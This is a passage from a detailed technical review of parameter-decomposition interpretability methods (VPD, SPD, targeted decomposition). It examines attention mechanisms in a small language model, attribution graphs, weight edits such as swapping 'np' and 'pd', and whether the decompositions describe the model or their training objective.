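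This is the best-supported of the three functions studied, because the weights, the scores and the ablations all support it. The result for the other query subcomponents is less informative than it looks, because most of them are important on only a fraction of tokens. Removing one would hardly change an average over all tokens, even if it mattered a lot on a few.

It is also unclear whether the pair is one mechanism shared between heads or several similar ones. If each head had its own mechanism but all read the same direction, their query weights would still add up to a rank-one matrix. VPD could then represent them as one subcomponent without increasing its loss, and the frequency penalty would not separate them because all would be needed on the same tokens. Most query and key subcomponents in the layer have some weight in every head, but Bushnaq and colleagues consider this only weak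 evidence of shared computation.

The directions that the heads read from overlapped about as much as those of random matrices, or slightly less, and the directions they wrote to overlapped about as much or slightly more. The heads may therefore be moving different information forward from recent tokens, which would let the layer pass on more than a single head could.

### Attention to syntax boundaries

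Query 316 also pairs with key subcomponent 119, which is important on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation marks, brackets and line breaks, but also some common words such as "the" and "and". Unlike the previous pair, this one tends to add most to the score at longer distances. The query is nearly always present, so the key determines when the pair has an effect.

Head 4 attends to boundaries many tokens back, while heads 0 and 5 attend to closer ones. Head 1 mainly increases a boundary token's attention to itself. The value subcomponents that best match what the heads read at these tokens also have labels such as "punctuation, syntax, and formatting tokens". This is consistent with the heads carrying forward information about the last boundary.

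Such information would help the model close brackets, continue a list or keep track of a quotation. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest these uses, which are reasonable guesses, but they didn't trace what later layers do with the information. They measured the pair's contribution to attention scores, which shows where the pair directs attention, but didn't run an ablation here like the one for recent tokens.

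### "It is" and "there is"

The third behaviour involves query subcomponent 308, which activates strongly on linking verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains". But it is usually important only when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here", and seldom when the verb follows "she" or "they".

The query-key pairs explain this, since a query has little effect unless a matching key occurs earlier in the text. Query 308 pairs strongly with two keys. Key 218 responds to "it", and key 485 responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Both pairs act mainly in head 3 and less in head 5. When the model reaches "is" in "there is", the pair with key 485 directs attention back to "there".

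The pairs overlap but are not identical. In a prompt containing "make it probable", the pair with key 218 attended to "it", but the pair with key 485 did not. Four value subcomponents are often important together with either key, and a fifth is often important together with key 485 only.

The pair with key 218 doesn't distinguish the "it" in "It is unusual", which refers to nothing, from the "it" in "It is mine", which refers to some object. The pair also produces false positives, in which a linking verb attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues call it an "overzealous" detector. They suspect that a better model would have a better detector, but don't know whether this model is too small or layer 1 is too early.

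These errors don't count against the decomposition, because the pair's contribution follows directly from the model's own weights and activations. If the attention really does go to the wrong "it", a good decomposition should include that mistake, which a label such as "detects 'it is'" would hide. As with syntax boundaries, though, the evidence covers only attention. Bushnaq and colleagues left the effect on later layers to future work, so even if their account is right, it doesn't show what the pair is for.

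### Subcomponents that don't fit

Despite the frequency penalty, some subcomponents seem to have two unrelated functions, sometimes one for positive activations and one for negative. One subcomponent in the layer 0 MLP is important on female names and text about women, but also in other contexts, many of them scientific.

Other cases are harder to classify, such as a value subcomponent in layer 1 labelled "distinguishes function words (positive) and content words (negative)". These might be two jobs, or the single job of telling the two kinds of word apart. The subcomponent is more than a minor part of the layer, since on text where key 119 matters, it is among the five value subcomponents that best match what each of the six heads reads.

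The automatic labels are sometimes wrong or incomplete. Two query subcomponents in layer 1 tend to activate just after the first token of a text, but their labels did not include this. Another label omitted that an MLP subcomponent in layer 2 is important when the model is about to predict a pronoun. The label for a value subcomponent described it as specific to mathematical notation, although it is sometimes active in the surrounding prose. Gemini received at most 30 passages for each subcomponent, and a function that depends on position or on the next word may not be obvious from the highlighted tokens.

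For some subcomponents, neither Gemini nor the researchers found a clear pattern. One label reads "heterogeneous subcomponent / lack of clear pattern", and another describes "diffuse firing on tokens within words/phrases". A confident label can be more misleading, as with output subcomponent 362 in layer 1, which is labelled "fires on names, citations, proper nouns and formatting tokens". When Bushnaq and colleagues examined it, it seemed to be active between an opening and a closing mark, but they couldn't work out which marks. Of all the output subcomponents, 362 most closely matches what head 1 writes on text where key 119 matters.

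The researchers don't report how many labels are accurate, and they chose most of their detailed examples themselves. They found the components cleaner in a two-layer model trained on simple stories, but those stories are much less varied than the larger model's training text. They suspect that VPD decomposed layer 1 of the larger model badly, because unusually many of that layer's MLP subcomponents feed the same neurons on the same tokens. All three attention behaviours come from this layer.

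## Tracing and editing predictions with components

The query-key pairs in layer 1 explain which tokens receive attention, but not how later layers use the information that attention brings forward. Bushnaq and colleagues draw attribution graphs to follow a prediction from the input tokens to the output. Each node is a subcomponent at one token position, and each edge has a numerical estimate of how strongly one node directly influences another.

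### What the edges measure

The attribution from a source subcomponent c′ to a target subcomponent c is

attr(c′ → c) = (∂a_c/∂a_c′)* · a_c′ · g_c′

Here a is the dot product of a subcomponent's read direction with the incoming activations, and g is its causal importance. The derivative measures how fast the target's activation changes with the source's. Multiplying the derivative by the source's activation estimates the source's whole contribution, and multiplying by the importance removes sources that aren't needed for that input.

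The asterisk means the gradient excludes paths through any other subcomponent. Suppose raising A's activation by 1 directly raises C's by 0.5. Raising A's by 1 also raises B's by 2, and each unit of B raises C's by 0.3. The ordinary derivative is 1.1, but the starred one is 0.5. The other 0.6 appears in the graph as a path from A to B to C. A direct edge can still skip several layers through the residual stream.

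Such a graph leaves out the biases and the ReLU. In the hand-set pentagon with feature 1 fully on, the attribution from the feature's subcomponent in W to the matching one in Wᵀ is 1.447, and so is the attribution from there to output 1. But the output is 1, because the bias subtracts 0.447. The graph also doesn't show that the ReLU would make the output zero if the feature's strength fell below 0.31.

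For this reason, Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish attribution graphs from computational graphs. A computational graph would include the functions that turn each node's inputs into its output, so it could be run on its own. An attribution graph only records how strongly nodes influenced one another on one input, so calculating the output still requires the original model. Its edges, like APD's attributions, rely on gradients, which can badly underestimate an effect that passes through a saturated softmax.

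### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the target model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The model usually needs hundreds of subcomponents even for a simple prompt, and many of them are used for predictions at other positions. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore prune the graph by keeping the subcomponents fixed and training new importances for this prompt alone. The training rewards a high probability for "her" after "lost" and penalises importance.

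They did this in two ways. One used random masks together with adversarial masks, which were found by searching for the most harmful ones. The other used the importances themselves as masks, so it tested only removing all the unneeded subcomponents at once. The table gives the probability of "her" for the two resulting graphs.

| How they pruned | Subcomponents kept | Masks equal to importances | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
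|---|---|---|---|---|
| With adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Without them | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents look like a nearly complete explanation until they are attacked with only four steps of gradient ascent. Pruning with random masks alone kept 14 subcomponents and did no better, since the probability under attack again fell below 0.0005.

According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six subcomponents are enough to make "her" likely but don't suppress pathways that would predict other words. For example, one subcomponent may favour "the" while another cancels its effect. Plain pruning drops both, but an attack can keep the first and remove the second.

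Bushnaq and colleagues also note that plainly pruned graphs often outperform the model on the task, which they take as a sign of unfaithfulness. That argument is weaker, because the graph with 150 subcomponents outperforms the model by even more when its importances serve as masks. The pruning objective rewards any rise in the probability of "her", so one would expect both graphs to outperform the model.

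The attack does separate them, but 0.443 is still below the model's 0.586, so the researchers conclude that the larger graph also misses some of the computation. That graph may also include unnecessary parts. They warn elsewhere that an attack on a single prompt can exploit noise, so some of the 150 may have survived only because they block such attacks.

### Two pathways, and a prince

In the larger graph, the two strongest positive influences on "her" come from different pathways. One carries gender forward from "princess", starting with two subcomponents in the layer 0 MLP, including the one that is important both on female names and in scientific text. A value subcomponent in layer 3 reads the result, and an attention output subcomponent writes it at the position of "lost". Removing this last subcomponent from the target model makes "his" the top prediction. The query and key subcomponents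 in this pathway are important on almost every token, so the model seems to move the information through its general attention to recent tokens, without a special mechanism for gender.

The other pathway starts at "lost". Verb subcomponents in the layer 0 MLP feed a layer 2 subcomponent whose importance depends on grammar as well as on the word. In "I'd like to do something like this", the layer 2 subcomponent is important on the first "like", which is a verb, but not on the second. It feeds another subcomponent that is important when the model is about to predict a pronoun.

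The six-part graph consists almost exactly of the strongest subcomponents in these pathways, four from the first and two from the second. When "lady" replaces "princess", the graph still predicts "her" with a probability of 0.895, though random masks reduce this to 0.275. Plain pruning therefore found parts that the model uses, but far from all of them.

For "The prince lost his crown", the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512, and adversarial pruning keeps 160 subcomponents. Of the 150 subcomponents in the princess graph, 95 reappear at the same positions, including the verb pathway, but the pathway for femaleness is missing. Plain pruning again leaves six subcomponents, but those that carry information from "prince" are less specific to gender. They respond in male and female contexts, though more often in male ones.

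Running the princess prompt with only these six components gives "his". Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model predicts male pronouns unless something indicates otherwise. The six-component graph is weak evidence for this because it fails under attack, but the ablation that turned "her" into "his" used the full model and also fits the explanation.

### Closing a bracket

The second case study uses the prompt "< u, v", after which the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Adversarial pruning keeps 158 subcomponents and plain pruning keeps 14. In layer 1, the subcomponents behind attention to recent tokens and to syntax boundaries help carry information about the opening bracket to "v". This supports the earlier guess that boundary information helps the model close brackets. The bracket information then helps activate a layer 2 query that matches keys on opening brackets, so the two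 attention layers work partly in series. Two MLP subcomponents in later layers favour the angle bracket in particular. Removing both lowers the probability of ">" to 0.046, and the model predicts other marks such as ")" instead.

This case is also the best evidence against plain masking, which uses the importances themselves as masks. Removing the graph's layer 1 attention output subcomponents from the target model lowers the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing them from the graph lowers it to 0.021 under adversarial masks but leaves it at about 1.000 under plain masking. Plain masking therefore makes these subcomponents look unimportant, although an ordinary ablation of the full model, which involves no attack on noise, shows that they matter.

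Bushnaq and colleagues believe that the same problem affects any circuit search that relies on masks without an adversary, which would include much of the published work. They are generalising from a few prompts in one small model, but Drori's finding that a pruning search could produce a circuit even for a nonsense task gives some independent reason for concern. A small circuit found this way shows that its parts can produce the output, but not that the model uses only those parts to produce it.

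### Editing emoticons by hand

Changing the write direction u of a subcomponent uvᵀ should change its output but not when it activates. Goodfire presents such edits as a test of whether subcomponents cleanly isolate the model's mechanisms, reasoning that those that do should allow targeted changes.

Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon with "o", as in the surprised face ":o". A rule about colons would not work, because colons have many other uses. They found six subcomponents in the second matrix of the layer 2 MLP that activate on the first character of an emoticon and hardly anywhere else, including on the same characters in other contexts. They edited one of the six:

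W′ = W − (u + αû)vᵀ

Here û is the unit vector in the direction that raises the score for "o" in the model's final matrix, and α sets the strength of the edit. The formula replaces uvᵀ with −αûvᵀ. The minus sign is needed because v·x is negative where this subcomponent fires. For example, if α = 3 and v·x = −2, the new term adds 6û to the residual stream.

They compared this edit with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common fine-tuning method that adds a trained low-rank matrix to the existing weights. They trained LoRAs for the same MLP matrix on 10 or 947 examples. Each example contained a token on which the chosen subcomponent was important, with 20 tokens on either side. Training rewarded "o" after that token and penalised changes to the other predictions.

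For a given probability of "o", the LoRAs trained on 947 examples changed other predictions less than the hand edit did, both on nearby tokens and across the whole dataset. Those trained on 10 examples changed them less on nearby tokens but more across the dataset. Bushnaq and colleagues chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to them, and they call the example "cherry picked". They suspect that a better write direction would reduce the hand edit's side effects, some of which may arise in the layer between the edit and the output.

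The comparison also measured success only on tokens where the edited subcomponent was active, so it doesn't show how many emoticons the edit missed. The LoRAs depended on the decomposition too, because their training examples were selected using the subcomponent's importances. These results give little reason to edit by hand if someone already has labelled examples, but the method may be more useful where labels are hard to get.

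### Fine-tuning a single number

Later in 2026, a Goodfire researcher combined the two approaches by fine-tuning the same model in its component basis, which means only rescaling existing subcomponents. The aim was to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. The most successful version trained a single number, the multiplier on a value subcomponent in layer 3 whose automatically generated label mentioned only German. In the best solutions this multiplier was negative, which reverses the sign of the subcomponent's output.

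Four tokens of German text were enough to raise the loss on German to about 10.8, the level of a uniform guess over the vocabulary, while the loss on English rose by less than 0.1. LoRAs spread over all the matrices needed 32 tokens. However, producing the decomposition and its labels had already used a lot of German text, so the comparison makes the single number look more data-efficient than it is.

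The training objective mistakenly protected only English, and the LoRAs usually damaged French, Spanish and Italian as well. An earlier version of the edit, which rescaled 16 subcomponents, also damaged these languages. Most of those subcomponents were labelled as responding to foreign languages in general. The single-number edit left French and Spanish almost unchanged. A LoRA confined to the same value matrix still damaged both, so restricting changes to that matrix was not enough to protect them.

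The edit did worsen predictions on Italian, and the subcomponent's examples suggested that it responds to Italian too. The edit thus showed that the subcomponent's label was incomplete. The researcher did not test whether sparse autoencoder features would have allowed an equally selective edit.

### Decomposing only what a task needs

These edits required decomposing the whole model, which took a lot of compute. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey decompose only the mechanisms that the model uses on a chosen set of inputs.

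Training on those inputs alone, as in the two-sentence experiment of *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, doesn't fully determine the components. If only feature 1 of the pentagon is ever on, a component must have the correct first column, but its other four columns can contain anything. Removing the component could then have arbitrary effects on the other features.

Targeted decomposition therefore trains on the chosen inputs and on ordinary text in parallel. Each matrix gets an extra component, Δ, which holds whatever the subcomponents leave out, like VPD's leftover term. On the chosen inputs, an adversarial search can remove any share of Δ, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output by themselves. On ordinary text, Δ always stays in place, whereas VPD requires its leftover term to be removable on every input. The importance penalty applies to the subcomponents on both kinds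 of text but never to Δ, so mechanisms that the chosen inputs don't use end up in Δ.

In the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted three of the inputs and recovered exactly three components. Training took about 500 steps, compared with 2,500 for the full decomposition.

The next experiment targeted only two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the 67-million-parameter model completes with "np" and "pd". Two runs with different random seeds produced very similar read directions, but the write directions of the query and key subcomponents were less similar. These write directions affect attention only through their dot products, so a query and a key can rotate together without changing the output.

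A second check compared this joint decomposition with separate ones for each prompt. Of the joint decomposition's 77 subcomponents, 69 had a strong match. Of those, 18 matched only in the numpy decomposition, 19 matched only in the pandas decomposition, and 32 seem to be used for both prompts.

This consistency is limited, since VPD's full decomposition marks 1,708 subcomponents as needed on the same inputs. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute much of the difference to merging. If two mechanisms in one matrix are always active together in a fixed proportion on the chosen inputs, one rank-one subcomponent can represent both. The choice of inputs therefore determines both which mechanisms the method finds and how finely it divides the model.

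### A submodel for CSS

A broader test targeted CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, and found 1,638 subcomponents using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a submodel from these alone and compared its predictions with the original model's. On CSS, the KL divergence was about 0.6, which means that the submodel gave the tokens the original predicted about 1.8 times less probability than the original did, on a geometric average. On every other language they tried, the divergence was at least 2, which corresponds to more than seven times less probability. On English text, the submodel tended to predict "the" repeatedly.

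Removing all 1,638 subcomponents would affect more than CSS, because many of them are also used on other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey instead looked for subcomponents that are often active on CSS and rarely elsewhere. Removing one of these made predictions on CSS worse and left predictions on other languages unchanged. One matters for predicting units such as "px" after numbers, and another for predicting indentation in CSS but not in Python.

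The submodel may still be incomplete. If a model has two mechanisms that do the same job, a method that minimises the number of components can keep one and leave the other in Δ. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small network to perform a copying task twice, once in each of two attention layers, and the decomposition missed many of the duplicates. They also found preliminary signs of missing duplicates in the CSS decomposition. An edit meant to erase knowledge could therefore leave a backup mechanism intact.

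### Swapping "np" and "pd"

The most demanding edit used a larger model with 12 layers and 85 million weights outside its token matrices. Targeting the same two import prompts gave 248 subcomponents. Removing those specific to one prompt erased that prompt's completion and left predictions on other text almost unchanged, with a KL divergence below 0.01. When Vigouroux and Sharkey trained on the two prompts without ordinary text or Δ, every subcomponent they found had large side effects on other text.

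They then chose two pairs of subcomponents, one pair in an attention value matrix and one in an MLP. In each pair, one subcomponent served numpy and the other pandas. They swapped the write directions within each pair, rescaled them to account for different activations, and left the read directions unchanged. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including inside ordinary code. On most other tokens, the divergence from the original model stayed below 0.1, even where that model predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons. They tried no other pairs, so they did not select the result from many failures.

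### What a successful edit proves

The emoticon edit shows that the subcomponent's read direction distinguishes the start of an emoticon from other text well enough to control a prediction. It reveals little about the subcomponent's original function, because the edit discarded its write direction. It also can't show that the subcomponent is one of the model's own parts, because LoRA produced an equally deliberate change with a low-rank matrix that wasn't part of the original model.

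The swap is better evidence because it reuses both directions. Attaching the numpy subcomponent's write direction to the pandas subcomponent produced "np", which should not have happened unless that direction carried something like "predict np". Training never rewarded this outcome, and Vigouroux and Sharkey predicted it before making the change. The result supports a specific claim about what each subcomponent reads and writes, but it covers only two short, memorised phrases, which Vigouroux and Sharkey describe as relatively easy to edit. Another way of dividing the same weights might also allow the same swap.

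## Whether a decomposition describes the model or its training objective

If another division of the weights would allow the same edits, a successful edit can't show which division is right. Infinitely many sets of components sum to the same weights, so the weights alone don't determine the components. The training objective selects among these sets by rewarding components that are simple and rarely needed, so finding such components may show only what the objective rewards.

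### Many ways to divide a matrix

The toy model's matrix W shows that the first premise is true. The column split gives one component per feature, Z₁ to Z₅. An equally exact split keeps Z₃, Z₄ and Z₅ but replaces the first two with a sum and a difference:

A has first row (0.787, 0.787, 0, 0, 0) and second row (0.572, 0.572, 0, 0, 0).

B has first row (0.416, −0.416, 0, 0, 0) and second row (−0.572, 0.572, 0, 0, 0).

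A and B each have rank one, and their sum is Z₁ + Z₂. Many more splits exist, because any five linearly independent read directions have matching write directions that make the five parts sum to W.

The columns score better on the objective than the new split does. When only feature 1 is on, A alone returns 0.5 for both feature 1 and feature 2, so the network needs B as well. The same is true when only feature 2 is on, so the new split uses an average of 1.4 parts per input, compared with 1 for the columns. If features 1 and 2 always came on together at equal strength, A alone would return the right values for both, the network would never need B, and the new split would score better. The weights would be the same in both cases, so the components partly describe the inputs.

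In the version of the toy model with an identity matrix between W and Wᵀ, even the inputs don't settle the matter. Any two perpendicular directions give two rank-one pieces that sum to the 2 × 2 identity matrix. So do these two:

The first piece has first row (1, −0.325) and second row (0, 0).

The second piece has first row (0, 0.325) and second row (0, 1).

Feature 1 needs only the first piece, feature 2 needs only the second, and the other three features need both, for an average of 1.6 pieces per input, compared with 2 for most perpendicular pairs. Ten solutions tie for the lowest average, one for each choice of two features. Perfectly minimising SPD's penalty would therefore treat two of the five features differently from the rest, although the identity matrix passes every direction through unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues argue in the SPD paper that such choices don't matter if one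 later groups the pieces into a single component. This is reasonable, but it makes the answer depend on the grouping step, which remains largely untested outside toy models.

The argument's conclusion is still too strong. An objective can only select from the divisions that the weights and inputs permit, and sometimes none of these is good. A result is informative if optimizing the objective could have failed to produce it. How informative it is depends on how easily a network without the supposed structure could satisfy the same objective.

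### Two answers for one matrix

APD and SPD decomposed the same network differently, the one that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Its MLP has an input matrix, which feeds the neurons, and an output matrix, which writes the neurons' activations back to the residual stream. Both methods divided the input matrix into one part per function. APD also divided the output matrix into about one part per function. SPD divided the output matrix into 50 rank-one subcomponents that were important together on every input tested, so they seem to form a single component of rank 50.

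Bushnaq and colleagues believe that SPD is right and that APD went wrong because k, the average number of components it could use per input, was poorly chosen. The component counts support this explanation. SPD's decomposition needs a shared output component whenever at least one function is active, which happens on about 63% of inputs. It also needs an average of one component per input for the active functions, which brings the total to about 1.63. APD's k was 1.28, too low to allow this decomposition.

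A larger k might not have been enough, though, because simplicity also favours APD's answer. Under Braun and colleagues' description-length formula with α = 8, an input with one active function takes about 23 bits if each function has its own rank-one output part, and about 421 bits if the functions share an output component of rank 50. SPD's importance penalty also favours APD's answer, because sharing the component means penalising 50 output subcomponents on every such input instead of one.

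The requirement that the parts sum to the weights works in the other direction. Suppose each of 100 rank-one parts produced the right output for its own function. The output matrix has only 50 inputs, one per neuron, so the parts would sum to roughly twice the actual weights. As in the earlier example of four lines in a plane, a leftover part would have to cancel the excess. APD can hide this leftover because it removes all the unselected parts at once. SPD gives unneeded parts random masks, so the excess and the leftover no longer cancel. The one-layer network has no nonlinearity after the output matrix to remove the resulting error.

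This result is the toy-model evidence that best addresses the worry that a decomposition describes its training objective rather than the model. SPD produced a decomposition that its sparsity penalty strongly disfavours, because the alternative failed under ablation. It did the same in deeper versions of the network, with one component of rank 50 spread over two layers and one of rank 51 spread over three.

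### When the penalty is too strong

The reply depends on the balance between the losses. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the one-layer network with importance penalties of different strengths and switched on one input at a time. When the penalty was too weak, each function used many subcomponents of the input matrix. A moderate penalty gave one input subcomponent per function and the shared output component. When the penalty was too strong, the output matrix split into roughly one subcomponent per function, much as in APD, though many of these subcomponents also had small importances for other functions.

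In the last problem, importances that should have been 1 fell far below it, and the masked network no longer matched the original well. A user could have noticed that mismatch without knowing the right answer. But between the extremes, the user has to decide how much error to accept in return for fewer parts.

Bushnaq and colleagues later reported that the splitting largely disappears without SPD's slightly negative masks, so most of it came from those masks. This makes the splitting a weaker example of a penalty creating parts that aren't in the model. It also shows that a minor design choice, a slope of 0.01 in the function that produces the masks, could combine with a strong penalty to double the number of parts. In a language model, nobody would have had an expected number of parts to compare with the result.

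### What counted as ground truth

The SPD paper describes its toy models as having known mechanisms, but the output matrix's mechanisms weren't known beforehand. Bushnaq and colleagues say they were originally unsure whether the matrix contained one mechanism per function or a single shared one. They settled on the shared one after seeing SPD's result, so that result can't count as recovering a known answer. The arithmetic above is better support because it doesn't depend on running SPD.

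They also note that SPD's result seems to fit a forthcoming mathematical theory of computation in superposition. That support is doubtful because Bhagat and colleagues concluded that this network probably doesn't compute in superposition. They found that the directions its neurons learn concentrate in the subspace for the top 50 eigenvalues of M, the matrix describing the accidental mixing of its inputs. The network may therefore be organised around 50 directions, each a mixture of many inputs, instead of 100 separate functions.

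SPD's 100 input parts don't contradict this, because they would exist whatever the network had learned. When a feature is off, it multiplies its column of the matrix by zero, so removing that column changes nothing, even if the weights are random. Similarly, in the toy model of superposition, a random 2 × 5 matrix W would split into columns as well as the trained one, provided that no two columns lay along the same line and the inputs were sparse.

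Recovering these parts is still a useful test of whether training can find a solution known to exist, and APD failed this test on some networks. But passing it doesn't show that SPD detects learned structure, because the solution follows from the sparsity of the inputs. A decomposition can satisfy its definition perfectly without describing how the network achieves its low loss.

### What ablation can establish

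The stronger reply is that the model's output has to stay the same when any combination of idle components is ablated. This condition rules out the lookup table with one component per input, and it decided between the two answers for the output matrix. It also gives the components a meaning that doesn't depend on whether they are unique. If a component is idle on an input, removing it there doesn't change the output, which is a fact about the target model's weights.

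But many different decompositions can have this property. All ten of the tied solutions for the identity matrix survive ablation equally well. VPD's decomposition of the language model has the property only approximately, since long searches find masks that ruin the model's output.

Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that every combination of components is a set of weights the original architecture could have. They compare the components to a different set of coordinates for the same parameters. This is an advantage over transcoders, but coordinates can be accurate and still arbitrary. The comparison also isn't exact when there are more components than dimensions, because individual components can contain weights that cancel out when the components are added together.

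Better evidence that a decomposition describes the model would be a match in some respect that the objective doesn't reward. VPD trains on the final output, not on the activations inside the network. When Bushnaq and colleagues added a loss for reproducing those activations, the error under random masks fell only from 0.41 to 0.33. Ordinary VPD therefore already achieves most of the internal match that direct training does, though this comparison doesn't show that the match is close in absolute terms.

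### Counting live subcomponents

If inventing ever narrower subcomponents could lower the objective's penalty, a decomposition should use more of them when more are available. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by decomposing the language model with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents (about 19,000 to 156,000). They counted a subcomponent as alive if it was active at least once per million tokens.

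The number of alive subcomponents stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 throughout this eightfold increase. Sparsity and accuracy also stayed roughly constant, so the extra subcomponents were unused. By contrast, transcoders with dictionaries of 4,000 and 32,000 entries used nearly all their entries. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern for every other model they decomposed, including toy models and a small model trained on simple stories.

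This is good evidence that VPD doesn't split features merely because it has room to. The exact count is less meaningful because it depends on the definition of "live". The run at the original size has 9,972 live subcomponents under the paper's other definition, which counts a subcomponent as live if its average importance is above one in a million.

A flat count also doesn't show that the number is a property of the model. Any objective that balances error against the number of parts may favor a particular number and leave the spare capacity unused. Separating the two explanations would require varying the penalties as well. Bushnaq and colleagues advise users that a frequency penalty that is too weak tends to give fewer subcomponents, each with several functions, which suggests that the penalties do affect the count.

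As a second check, Bushnaq and colleagues took each transcoder feature in the smaller dictionary and looked for features in the larger one whose write directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 to its own. In the per-layer transcoders, 57% of features had more than one match, which is what splitting would produce. Between VPD's smallest and largest decompositions, only 2.7% of subcomponents had more than one match.

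However, the low figure may have a less favourable explanation: many of VPD's subcomponents may have had no match at all, because their similarity across decompositions is generally low. A feature counts as having "not more than one match" whether it appears once, has split into unrecognisable pieces or has vanished. The flat count is therefore better evidence than this comparison.

### Repeating the decomposition

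Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed the same language model five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values. For each part in one run, they found the most similar part in another and averaged the cosine similarities. This average is 1 if the runs find the same parts.

| What they compared | Average best match |
|---|---|
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
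| VPD subcomponents as whole matrices | 0.28 |
| VPD subcomponents grouped into components | 0.32 |
| Untrained VPD subcomponents as whole matrices | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the model's output | 0.44 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on each layer's activations | 0.81 |

Training makes the parts from different runs clearly more similar than chance would, but not the same. Two directions with a cosine of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart. The score for whole subcomponents is lower because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines of their read and write directions.

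Some of this disagreement could be harmless. Two runs might find the same high-rank component but split it into different rank-one pieces, since a matrix such as the identity can be split in many ways. If so, grouping the pieces should restore the agreement, but it raises the score only from 0.28 to 0.32. This isn't conclusive, because the researchers hadn't tuned the grouping carefully. An average score could also be low because many subcomponents are unstable, even if a core of them is stable.

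Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight these scores deserve. They think it quite possible that a network has many equally good and mechanistically faithful sets of mechanisms rather than a single true one. They rank consistency below faithfulness, which is reasonable because a method can be consistently wrong. Singular value decomposition, for example, gives the same answer every time if the singular values differ, but it still misses the columns of W. However, if many sets of mechanisms are equally good, we can't say that VPD has found *the* parts of the model. A claim about a particular subcomponent, such as the one for recent tokens, needs evidence that the subcomponent reappears in other runs, or that the conclusion would hold even if it didn't.

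Varying the seed tests whether the method is stable, not whether it finds structure where there is none. The untrained subcomponents in the table don't test this either, because they randomise the decomposition but not the target model. A test would need to decompose a network with random weights and compare it with the trained network on the number of parts needed, the error and the interpretability of the parts. A freshly initialised language model makes nearly the same prediction for every input, so it might need few parts for that reason alone. A fairer control would randomise the directions in a trained model's matrices while keeping their singular values. If the random network did as well as the trained one, the sparsity of VPD's decomposition would be weak evidence of structure learned in training.

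Other researchers have applied these methods with mixed results, but neither Christensen and Smith nor Cao and colleagues repeated the decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model. Goodfire has released the code and training records, so other groups can try to repeat it.

### Choices that remain

Several properties of the components come from the method by design. VPD requires every subcomponent to read one direction and write one direction, so a mechanism that rotates a plane, which has rank two, has to appear as two subcomponents. The SPD paper (Bushnaq et al.) points out that one could instead use subcomponents that span all the layers, which would probably divide the same network differently.

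The frequency penalty has a large effect as well. VPD's published settings penalize each use of a subcomponent needed at 97% of token positions about four times as heavily as each use of one needed at one position in 10,000. The penalty on each use also depends on batch size, because the frequency penalty counts uses per batch. Doubling the batch would raise it by about 9% for a subcomponent needed at 2% of positions.

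VPD's objective doesn't reward interpretability, but the choices Bushnaq and colleagues made while developing the method probably favoured it. They added the frequency penalty partly because they had seen subcomponents with two unrelated functions, and they changed the method many times in response to results. Interpretable components are therefore probably not fully independent evidence that a decomposition describes the model. Decomposing new models with the settings fixed in advance would be a cleaner test.

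The number of parts needed on an input also depends on how small an effect one is willing to ignore. VPD treats importance as largely all or nothing, while the real effects of subcomponents range from large to negligible. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing importances with a sliding scale, so that one decomposition could give a short, rough description or a long, accurate one. That would be less misleading than a single count, because the model doesn't determine how much error is acceptable.

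Even their encouraging preliminary finding about neurons may partly reflect the objective. They measured how often two subcomponents of an MLP's input matrix strongly affect the same neurons at the same time, and the results suggested simpler interactions than in the worst case. They suspect this is because it is hard to make many subcomponents removable if many of them interact. If so, the objective selected for simple interactions. The finding would still be evidence about the model, since its weights had to permit such a division, but other valid divisions might interact in more complicated ways.

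### Are transformers sparse at all?

A more basic objection is that transformers may not compute using parts that are inactive on most tokens. If most of the computation on each token uses most of the network, a method that rewards inactive parts will distort most of the computation and describe only the exceptions accurately.

VPD's results don't settle whether a decomposition describes the model or its training objective. Keeping only the subcomponents needed at each token position raises the loss by 0.23. This increase might be noise from imperfect training, or it might be the combined effect of removing many parts that each contribute a little, as would happen in a denser network.

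VPD can represent parts that are always needed, despite the penalty on them. The query subcomponent behind attention to recent tokens is important at nearly every position. One attention output subcomponent in layer 3 seems to act as a constant offset. In the bracket-closing example, removing it essentially destroyed the prediction of ">", while removing all the other layer 3 output subcomponents in the graph lowered the probability only from 0.547 to 0.498. Bushnaq and colleagues think this subcomponent only sets the typical size of later activations.

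Computation that is always active is harder to divide into mechanisms. Ablation separates two mechanisms using inputs that depend on one but not the other. If no such inputs exist, the objective provides little reason to prefer one division over another, as with the identity matrix. VPD is therefore least informative about the parts of a network that are active most often. This could matter for safety, because a mechanism that steers a long text toward some outcome might be active on most tokens. Nobody knows how much of a large model's computation is active this often.

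### Do raw weights avoid the problem?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim argue that studying individual weights avoids this question, because it doesn't require a second training run to choose the parts. In a dense model, however, the choice of parts is still arbitrary, because rotating the residual stream changes what each weight does without changing the model's behaviour.

Sparse training removes most of that freedom by making nearly all the weights zero, but it brings back an objective that rewards having few parts. This time the objective shapes the model as well as its description. The nonzero weights are the sparse model's actual parts, so they can't be artifacts in the way a learned component can. But we may learn little from them about an ordinary model that learned the same task without pressure to be sparse.

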